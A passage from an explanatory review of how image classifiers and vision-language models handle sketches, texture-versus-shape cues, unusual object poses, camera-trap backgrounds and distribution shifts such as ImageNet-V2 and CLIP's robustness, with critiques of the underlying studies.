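These accuracies look very low for a task that people supposedly find easy. Participants chose from 1,854 labels, many of them close in meaning, and could give up to five guesses per sketch. The researchers pooled all the guesses, so someone who entered "lion", "tiger" and "cat" for a lion apparently contributed two wrong answers. The sketches were also crude, since about 90% of the artists drew with a mouse or trackpad. Even so, the guesses for four-second sketches were closer in meaning to the right answer than expected by chance.

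The models followed the same pattern on all three measures. Their raw accuracies are not comparable with people's, because the models chose among only 128 labels and had some training on sketches. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to name the sketches from the activations in each model's last main block. This tests whether a model's features distinguish a drawn lion from a drawn dog, but not whether the original model would have called the drawing a lion.

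The researchers therefore asked whether models and people succeeded on the same kinds of sketches, were unsure about the same ones and made similar mistakes. Models and people agreed to some extent, but on all three measures even the best model agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions from the web, was among the best. All 17 models date from 2023 or earlier, and none was a VLM.

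A related test used CLIPasso, a program that draws by adjusting a fixed number of strokes until CLIP's features for the sketch resemble those for a photograph. People gave its 32-stroke sketches labels similar to those they gave human sketches. The labels diverged when the sketches had only a few strokes, so the strokes that best preserve CLIP's features for a lion are probably not the ones a person drawing quickly would choose.

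### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known explanation for these difficulties is that image classifiers rely on texture. It comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), a study of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Elephant skin looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, and a small patch may be enough to identify the animal. A network that learned to recognize the skin would not need to learn the elephant's outline.

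Texture is a strong clue to the correct label on ImageNet. One network in the study could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fitted together, yet the correct label was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of the photographs. ResNet-50, a standard network that uses the whole picture, reached 92.9% on the same measure.

Geirhos and colleagues tested four networks and human volunteers on photographs of 16 kinds of objects, then on versions with less and less texture. The networks and the people both did almost perfectly on colour and greyscale photographs. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the difference was even larger on drawings made of edges. This fits the texture account, but it would also happen if the networks struggled with any picture that looks unlike a photograph.

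The researchers therefore made 1,280 cue-conflict images, which still resembled photographs but contained contradictory cues. In one, an image-processing program gave a cat an elephant's skin but kept the cat's outline. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second, and participants chose one of the 16 categories, with no right answer. ResNet-50 assigned a 64% probability to the cat with elephant skin being an Indian elephant.

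Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a model classifies 100 images of cats with elephant skin as "cat" 12 times, "elephant" 48 times and something else 40 times. Its shape bias is 12 / (12 + 48) = 20%, because only the "cat" and "elephant" answers count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, and ResNet-50 had 22.1%.

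### Training on restyled photographs

To test whether the network's design or its training data was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that an elephant might appear in the brushstrokes of a seascape. Texture then no longer predicted the label. Even after training on these images, the network limited to small patches had the correct label among its five best guesses only 10.0% of the time.

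A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0% accuracy and had a shape bias of 81%. The same architecture can evidently learn to use shape when texture no longer identifies the object. So texture was a shortcut on ordinary photographs, like location in the pictures of stars and moons.

The best guess of the network trained on restyled pictures was correct for 60.2% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Training on both kinds of pictures, followed by more training on ordinary ones, raised accuracy to 76.7%.

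The restyled network also coped better with noise, low contrast and every other distortion the researchers tried except blur, though it had trained on none of them. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's reliance on shape, arguing that rain or noise easily spoils a texture but leaves an outline recognisable.

The experiment can't establish this, because restyling not only makes texture useless but also exposes the network to a huge variety of surfaces, which might itself improve robustness. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which restyling may have improved robustness independently of shape bias. It also cites evidence that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a model copes with new kinds of images. A developer who wants a robust model therefore has to test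 its robustness directly.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Some of the cue-conflict images don't show their shape or texture clearly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a keyboard with elephant texture in which the keyboard is unrecognisable. They also asked people to identify the shape or the texture in such images and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. If people can hardly tell what the texture is, they will rarely choose it, so the 96% figure for humans probably overstates their preference for shape.

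Burgert and colleagues add two reasons why the test may exaggerate the difference between people and networks. Participants answered by clicking icons showing each object's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which made networks that collect evidence from the whole picture more likely to answer by texture.

The ratio can also be misleading. Kim and colleagues compare a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures with one that recognises 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, though the first recognises only a tenth as many shapes and textures. A model's shape bias can also rise because it gets worse at recognising textures.

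Scores also depend on which answers are permitted. A network whose best guess for a picture is "rabbit" may get credit for "cat" if "rabbit" isn't on the list. Kim and colleagues report that convolutional networks recognised 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when all labels counted, and 20% and 30% with a restricted list. Shape bias calculated from these averages would rise from 16% to 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and pictures.

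Even a perfect version of the test would be narrow in scope. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that it measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, while in ordinary photographs they agree. A network that classifies an image by texture may also contain information about shape.

Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by removing one cue at a time and recording how much of its accuracy each model kept. They smoothed surfaces to suppress texture. They cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disturb the overall shape. Shuffling a six-by-six grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel.

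| Cue disturbed | Accuracy that ResNet-50 kept |
|---|---|
| Texture | 80% |
| Overall shape | 83% |
| Local shape | 28% |

When local shape was disturbed, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, so the 80% figure does not show accuracy without texture. Shuffling 36 pieces also creates many false edges, which may themselves confuse a network. The researchers chose most of the pictures from those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which may contain several strong cues.

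For stick figures, the two accounts lead to much the same prediction. A stick figure has no texture and hardly any local shape, since an arm is just a line. It has only the overall arrangement, and removing that from images had little effect on the older ResNet-50's accuracy.

### Shape bias in vision-language models

The networks Geirhos and colleagues tested are now mainly of historical interest, and later models have a much higher shape bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave the cue-conflict images to a range of VLMs and asked them to choose one of the 16 categories for each.

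| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| VLMs from 2023 and 2024 | 53–74% |
| CLIP | about 60% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs | 81% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs | 22% |

Gavrikov and colleagues report that most of the VLMs had a higher shape bias than CLIP, which many of them use as a vision encoder, and suggest that adding a language model changes how a system uses visual cues. Their comparison of 11 VLMs with the encoders inside them only weakly supports this. Two VLMs had a significantly higher shape bias than their encoders, two had a significantly lower one, and the average was almost the same. Most of the increase in shape bias over ResNet-50 therefore came from the encoder.

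Language may still be responsible, but at an earlier stage, because CLIP learned from captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides some support, reporting that on small pictures with conflicting cues, encoders trained with language guidance relied more on shape than standard encoders did.

The language model affects whether shape or texture decides the answer. Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias of one vision-language model between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt, with little change in accuracy. Prompts that favoured texture often worked better than prompts that favoured shape. The encoder's output contained both cues, but the language model tended to suppress one of them.

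According to Gavrikov and colleagues, the only models known to reach the human level in 2024 were image generators that researchers had turned into classifiers. The problems with the human score make it unclear how meaningful that comparison is. The VLMs are also two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current VLMs perform.

### Recent tests with sketches

More recent studies have given VLMs actual drawings, though for tasks other than naming them. *O3SLM* (Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use a rough sketch of, say, a dog to find or count the dogs in a photograph. It reports that open models did this poorly, and that commercial models understood sketches to some extent but were weak at connecting them with places in a photograph.

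The O3SLM paper attributes these failures to a lack of training data that combines sketches, photographs and text. The team used a program to make millions of sketches from photographs, then used some of them to train LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, first on 600,000 examples and then on specific tasks. The resulting model, O3SLM, did better than the other open models and than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were no longer the leading commercial models in late 2025. The task is also harder than recognition, since a model could know that the drawing shows a dog and still fail to find the dog in the photograph.

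Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, gave nine VLMs a sketch, the name of the object and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked them to put the parts in the order a person had drawn them. One score was the longest sequence of parts that appeared in the same order in the model's list and the person's, as a share of the whole list. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89, small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.85, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.66. A random order of four parts would score 0.60 on average, so the oldest models did little better than guessing.

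The newer models did best on objects that nearly everyone draws in the same order, such as a coffee cup, and worse on angels and pigs, which people draw in different orders. Utintu and colleagues also ran the test with a blank picture, with no picture and with the wrong sketch, and concluded that the order comes from the language model. The models seem to have learned how people usually draw a cup, which can look like a human understanding of drawings. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' system could answer many picture questions without the pictures.

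Finding the parts does require the picture, and VLMs have succeeded at this. Utintu and colleagues asked five open models where a part was, such as the handle of a cup, and used only three attention heads per question to measure which areas of the sketch received the most attention. Although none of the models had been trained for this task, these areas overlapped the right part more often than those chosen by two systems trained specifically to find regions, at least by loose and moderate standards of overlap.

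On questions about location, disabling the three heads that the method chose most often reduced the models' preference for the correct answer by 0.118, compared with 0.010 for other heads in the same layers. The models therefore use this information when they answer.

Success depends on how much detail the drawing contains. In a pilot experiment, the researchers removed the colour from photographs, then replaced them with sketches at three levels of detail. The model's attention fell on the right parts in the more detailed sketches but missed them more often as the sketches became sparser. It stayed almost as concentrated as before, so when the model failed to locate an arm, its attention still fell on one small area, as if the arm were there.

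## Familiar objects in unusual positions and settings

An overturned school bus has the colour and texture that a stick figure lacks, and only its position is unusual. People mostly photograph objects the right way up, from a convenient angle and in their usual settings. A model trained on such photographs may learn what a bus looks like from the front, on a road, but little about how it looks from other angles or in other places.

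### Objects turned at random

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this with 3D models of 30 objects from traffic scenes, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. A graphics program can draw a 3D model from any angle, so they could change an object's position while keeping everything else the same.

The researchers first checked that the drawings were realistic enough for Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, to recognize. It correctly identified 83% of the drawings that showed objects in common views, compared with 77% of ImageNet's photographs. They then turned the objects to random angles and placed them at random points in the frame and at random distances. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of these positions.

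Rotation does not explain all of the errors. The classifier's correct answers clustered where objects were close to the camera, so it probably missed some objects because they looked small. But it was far more accurate on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, so rotation must still matter a great deal.

Alcorn and colleagues tested how small a change could make the classifier fail. They took 100 positions of each object that it had classified correctly and changed one thing at a time.

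| Change | Smallest change that caused an error (median) | Share of random changes that caused an error (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left or right | 10.3° | 69% |
| Tipping forwards or backwards | 8.0° | 83% |
| Tilting to one side | 9.2° | 81% |
| Moving sideways | 2 pixels | 42% |
| Moving up or down | 4.5 pixels | 49% |
| Moving nearer or further away | 5.4% change in size | 81% |

These starting positions came from the random search, so many were probably close to the limit of what the classifier could recognise. The figures don't mean that turning a bus eight degrees from a straight front view would cause an error.

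Another widely quoted result is that AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 99.9% of the positions that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. This is little evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random positions. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 28% of cases, which is stronger evidence because there were 1,000 labels to choose from.

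The researchers also trained AlexNet on images of the 30 objects in unusual positions. Its error rate on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same categories it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned how those 3D models looked from odd angles.

Later networks did much better. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) describes very large networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images as "quite robust" to such poses.

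### Household objects photographed to order

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) used real photographs for *ObjectNet*. They paid nearly 6,000 online workers to pose and photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker chose an object from a short list, and a phone app assigned one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles. To help the worker line up the object, the app overlaid the camera picture with a box in the required position, with labels on faces such as the front and top of a chair. The app didn't show example pictures, because these might have led workers to pick typical-looking objects.

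The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. They rejected many because workers had photographed a picture on a screen. The final set covers 313 kinds of objects, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories, so the researchers could test ImageNet classifiers on them directly.

Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings than on ImageNet pictures of the same categories. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the unusual photographs correctly. In a pilot test, seven people who named the objects they saw in each scene were about 95% accurate.

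Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the three things they varied, which were the room, the object's rotation and the camera angle. For each kind of object, they ranked the rooms from best to worst by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the results over all the objects. They did the same for rotations and camera angles. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst camera angles.

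This method exaggerates the effects because it compares the best and worst of several small samples. With about 40 photographs per room for each kind of object, chance alone would produce a gap of around 10 points. Rotation surely has a real effect, but the 20-point figure is a poor measure of its size.

Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on some of the photographs raised its accuracy to only 39% with eight examples per category and 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight examples per category had raised accuracy by an average of about 37 points.

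### Cropping and wrong labels

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the test does not separate recognising an object from finding it. ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up, while a photograph of a spatula in a kitchen may also contain a stove, a pan and a table. A classifier that correctly identifies the stove in that photograph gets no credit.

Borji drew boxes around the right objects in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and ran six classifiers on the cropped pictures. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than in his own tests on whole pictures. For bananas, one of the easiest categories after cropping, it rose from 27% to 70%.

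But Borji's scores for whole pictures were lower than the published ones, whose code was not yet available. Compared with the published scores, the gain from cropping was only 10 to 15 points, or roughly a quarter to a third of the drop. Even a full 30-point gain would leave a gap of at least 15 points, and Borji agrees that the dataset is much harder than ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) later used the same boxes and also found a solid improvement from cropping.

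Borji also found photographs with wrong labels, and others that people could hardly recognise, including one of a tennis racket. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, estimated the number of wrong labels with the help of two recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, which tend to make different mistakes. The two models gave the same answer for 11,916 of the 18,574 photographs, and that answer contradicted the label in 8.96% of cases. On ImageNet pictures of the same categories, with carefully corrected labels, they were jointly wrong 5.30% of the time. The researchers attribute the excess to bad labels:

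(0.0896 − 0.0530) × 11,916 ≈ 436 photographs

They call this a lower bound, but it assumes that the two models are jointly wrong equally often on both datasets. ObjectNet's unusual poses could easily cause more joint errors, which would make the true number smaller. The estimate is only 2.3% of the photographs. Even if the label were wrong every time the two models jointly contradicted it, the share would be under 6%. So wrong labels can explain only a small part of a 40-point drop, unless they are much more common in photographs where the models disagreed.

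The same figures give a rough idea of how current models perform. Both models' predictions matched the label on about 10,850 photographs, so each model was right on at least 58% of the total, twice ResNet-152's score. Their accuracy could be much higher.

### Animals at a new camera

Barbu and colleagues varied the room along with the object's position. Camera traps, which biologists leave in one place to photograph passing animals, make the background easier to study because it stays nearly the same in every picture from one camera.

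Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained Inception-v3 on pictures from ten of the cameras to name 15 kinds of animals, such as coyotes and bobcats. They then tested it on pictures taken by the same ten cameras on other days and on pictures from nine new cameras in the same region.

| Input | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
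|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, using the most confident answer in a burst of pictures | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The error rate roughly doubled at new sites in every version of the test. Adding training pictures from the same cameras barely helped. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

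The error at familiar sites may be too low to be a fair baseline. The researchers trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days, so the same coyote could appear in both sets under similar light.

Detecting animals transferred to new sites better than identifying their species did. A separate detector's average precision fell only from about 77 to 71, and the difference almost vanished when it could use the clearest picture in a burst. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) built on this by proposing one general detector for use everywhere and a small classifier trained on labelled pictures from each new region.

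*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) made the task harder by testing models in a different region with some new species, and concluded that existing methods could not handle it. Researchers evidently still don't regard the problem as solved, since *WildIng* (2026) uses the pictures from the Southwest, together with others from the Serengeti, to test how wildlife models perform when the region changes.

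### How a background becomes a shortcut

A 2018 paper by Beery and colleagues shows three photographs of cows with the labels a commercial recognition service gave them. For a cow in a pasture, the service's top label was "cow". For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

A model trained on the camera-trap data can come to depend on the scenery, because each site had its own mix of species. Suppose there are two training sites with 1,000 pictures each. The first has 900 pictures of coyotes and 100 of bobcats, and the second has 100 of coyotes and 900 of bobcats. A model that only recognises the site and names its most common animal is right 90% of the time.

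The site is also easier to learn than the animal, because the same rocks and bushes fill most of every picture taken there, while the animal may be small, blurred or half hidden. Early in training, the model therefore lowers its loss fastest by learning the background.

Once it has done so, it has less reason to learn about the animals. With cross-entropy, the strength of the correction from each picture is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave the right label. At the start, p is 0.5 and so is the correction. After the model has learned the sites, p is 0.9 for the common animal and 0.1 for the rare one. The average correction that can teach it to tell the animals apart is then

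0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

or about a third of what it was. The model still learns about the animals, but more slowly, and it keeps using the site because the site really does carry information.

This does little harm when the animal is clear. In a dark picture from the first site, however, the animal's shape might favour a bobcat by only 4 to 1, while the site favours a coyote by 9 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 4 for a coyote, so "coyote" is the best answer at that site. At a new site with similar bushes but equal numbers of both animals, the animal in the same picture has an 80% chance of being a bobcat, but the model still answers "coyote".

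Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it more than halved the error at new sites. It also halved the error at familiar sites, so part of the benefit must come from making the animal larger and easier to see. The error on cropped pictures was still more than twice as high at new sites as at familiar ones. Some background remains in each crop, and the cameras also differ in angle, lighting and type of flash, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scenery.

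Recent models also use the surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues showed eight models only the largest labelled object in each ImageNet picture, accuracy was 6 to 11 points lower than with the whole picture. The comparison favoured whole pictures, because many contain several objects and naming any of them counted as correct. Still, the surroundings are useful in ordinary photographs, and a model that ignored them completely would probably do worse on most of these.

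### People and networks on rotated objects

People can also struggle to recognize objects in random poses, so networks' error rates are more informative when compared with people's. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and networks on the same 147 pictures of 51 objects, rendered from 3D models without a background. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed immediately to interrupt further processing of the image. Everyone then saw the same pictures again without a time limit.

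| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (mean) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, but the classifiers' scores fell by over 30 points. The five classifiers still scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were only 10 degrees from upright.

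The rotated pictures were harder for the classifiers than a random sample of poses would have been. Nearly half were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified, while it failed on only 14.5% of random poses. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. If the test had mixed the two kinds in the proportions found among random poses, the average would have been about 76%, still far below the human score.

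EfficientNet's 14.5% is also a large improvement over Inception-v3, which misclassified the median object in 97% of positions. The objects and tests differ, and Alcorn and colleagues also varied the distance, but these differences probably don't explain all of the improvement.

In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash almost matched people at recognizing objects in unusual poses, so not every vision-language model (VLM) struggles with them. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that VLMs may benefit from comparing the picture with the two suggested names, or that Gemini may have had different training data. The first explanation cannot fully account for Gemini's result, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the same names and did worse than the average classifier.

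### What longer viewing adds

At 40 milliseconds, people scored about the same as the classifiers on rotated objects. It would be natural to conclude that a first glance works like one of these networks, which process a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Ollikka and colleagues tested this idea by checking whether people and networks failed on the same pictures, using a measure called error consistency:

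κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time, independently of the other, they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.5.

The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. In one picture, every classifier mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people chose correctly. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline could be mistaken for a lampshade's, but the networks identified it. The researchers suggest that at first glance, people rely on overall structure and networks on details, much as in the earlier work on shape and texture. They base this on a few examples and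 note that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

The extra viewing time clearly helped people, but how it helped is less clear. The comparison with unlimited time doesn't isolate the effect of viewing time, because participants had already seen the pictures once and could read the two names while looking. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds has neither problem, and accuracy on rotated objects still rose by almost 19 points with the longer viewing time.

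Extra viewing time may help because the brain collects more evidence, since visual signals are noisy and some kinds of detail arrive later than others. Another possible reason is recurrence, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that signals travel mainly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds and that recurrence begins after that. A pattern shown at 40 milliseconds would interrupt recurrence, while one shown at 150 milliseconds would leave time for some of it. The two explanations are compatible, since the brain could use recurrent circuits to collect the evidence.

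Eye movements and signals from other parts of the brain probably contribute later, but they are unlikely to explain the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because researchers believe they take at least 150 milliseconds to begin.

Older experiments also suggest a gradual process. In 1985 work by Jolicoeur (cited by Abbas and Deny, and by Ollikka and colleagues), the time people needed to recognise an everyday object increased in proportion to its angle from upright. People mentally turning the object upright could explain this, but so could people collecting evidence more slowly.

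Abbas and Deny suggest that networks may fall short because they lack recurrence. Gemini's result casts doubt on this, at least if Gemini works like other VLMs, whose encoders process a picture in a single pass. People may need extra time because of how their brains work, while a model with enough suitable training could reach the same accuracy in a different way.

### Rotation in tests from 2026

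Newer tests require models to reason about rotation rather than just name rotated objects. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) includes pictures whose meaning changes when they are turned upside down. Vision-language models could recognise the upside-down picture when they saw it, but often failed to predict from the original what it would look like.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) covers the reverse problem, working out how an object has turned. On average, 12 models could tell whether an object had turned at all in 87.8% of cases, and the strongest were almost perfect, but the models were poor at estimating the angle. A simple probe trained on their activations estimated the rough angle much better than they did. As with the counts of shapes and stones, some of the information was present in the models but missing from their answers.

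The newest systems still vary widely on visual puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for 24 kinds of puzzle, including folding, jigsaws and three-dimensional views. GPT-6 Astra was right on 92.6% of the standard puzzles and 80.6% of those outside the standard distribution. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. These puzzles are harder than naming an overturned bus, so a model that scores low on them may still name the bus correctly.

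## Does more training data remove the failures?

The classifiers that failed on overturned buses and line drawings had learned from about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Models since trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more do better on most tests with unusual images, but they also do better on ordinary ones. To find out whether the extra data helps with atypical inputs in particular, researchers need to know how much improvement on those inputs to expect from a model that is better overall.

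### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found a way to predict this while checking whether ten years of work on the same test pictures had made ImageNet scores too optimistic. They collected 10,000 new photographs, called ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same website, Flickr, chose pictures from about the same years, and gave the paid workers who checked the labels the same instructions.

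Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. ResNet-152, for example, went from 78.3% to 67.0%, while chance could account for a difference of only about one point. If tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

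Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost as well as they had originally. People do about equally well on both sets, so an unintended shift that people barely notice lowered the models' scores by more than 10 points.

### Effective robustness

The line gives the accuracy to expect on the new photographs from a model with a given accuracy on the old ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used such lines as a baseline and defined effective robustness as

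ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary images, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted images, and β is the shifted accuracy that standard ImageNet models with the same acc₁ would reach. Two imaginary models illustrate the idea. The table also includes the predictions from the line for ImageNet-V2.

| Model | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Predicted for shifted images | Effective robustness |
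|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |

B is the better choice for anyone who just needs a classifier, because it is more accurate on both sets. But A's accuracy drops much less than expected when the images change, and whatever its developers did differently might help other models too.

A method can raise effective robustness by making a model worse on ordinary images, so high effective robustness is not always useful. Taori and colleagues found this with models trained to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to mislead them. On a test with neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, but the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 percentage points lower than a normal ResNet-50.

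"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 models. Methods that protected models against artificial noise mostly did not help with natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2. Training on more, and more varied, pictures was the main exception, but it improved the best models by only about 1 to 2 points, and not reliably. One network trained on Google's private collection of 300 million pictures gained 1.1 points, while another lost 0.2.

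Three more test sets come up often in this research:

- ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet test pictures to which a program has added noise, blur, fog or compression errors.
- ImageNet-R shows 200 ImageNet categories as paintings, sculptures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-A contains real photographs that its makers chose because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.

Because ImageNet-A was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassified, accuracy on it does not rise linearly with accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and accuracy rises steeply for stronger ones.

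### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to gain a lot of effective robustness. It learned from 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text. To classify a picture without training CLIP on ImageNet, researchers write a short caption for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and choose the caption whose features best match the picture's.

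CLIP models lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy when tested on ImageNet-V2 instead of ImageNet, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). One of the smaller CLIP models scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNet-V2. The trend line for standard ImageNet models predicts 50.2% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with that ImageNet score, so its effective robustness, the accuracy above that prediction, was nearly 6 points.

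CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways at once, and Fang and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes of its robustness. They could rule out the number of training images because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

To test the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the pictures with ordinary labels. For a given accuracy on ImageNet, both models did about equally well on the shifted sets, and far worse than CLIP. The researchers then trained a model without the full captions on about 15 million Flickr pictures known to work well for CLIP training. It learned first from the pictures alone, then from labels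 that a program produced by searching the captions for category names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the full captions did only slightly better, with 37.9% and 19.9%.

The wording of the captions at test time and the type of loss function made little difference either, which left the training distribution as the remaining explanation. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers train on a huge variety of pictures that nobody has labelled.

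Fang and colleagues describe the better distribution as more diverse, but their experiments compare whole collections and don't show which property of a collection helps. A broad collection may teach a model to recognise objects in a more general way that works on kinds of pictures it has never seen. Or the collection may simply contain the kinds of pictures that the test-makers thought of as unusual. Sketches of dogs, for example, are atypical for a model trained on ImageNet but common on the web.

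### Removing pictures that resemble the test

To separate these, researchers can take the relevant pictures out of the training set and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this with LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web. They removed duplicates, which left about 200 million pictures, and then added ImageNet's training set.

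One test was ImageNet-Sketch, which shows ImageNet's categories as black-and-white drawings. There was good reason to suspect that look-alikes in the training data were raising CLIP's accuracy, because LAION contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model was right about 69% of the time on sketches with a duplicate in its training set and 35% on those whose closest match was poor.

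For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION picture that resembled the sketch more closely than that picture did. The remaining LAION pictures were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet's are. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the features that another CLIP model computed for the pictures.

| Training set | Pictures removed | Ordinary ImageNet test | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
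|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

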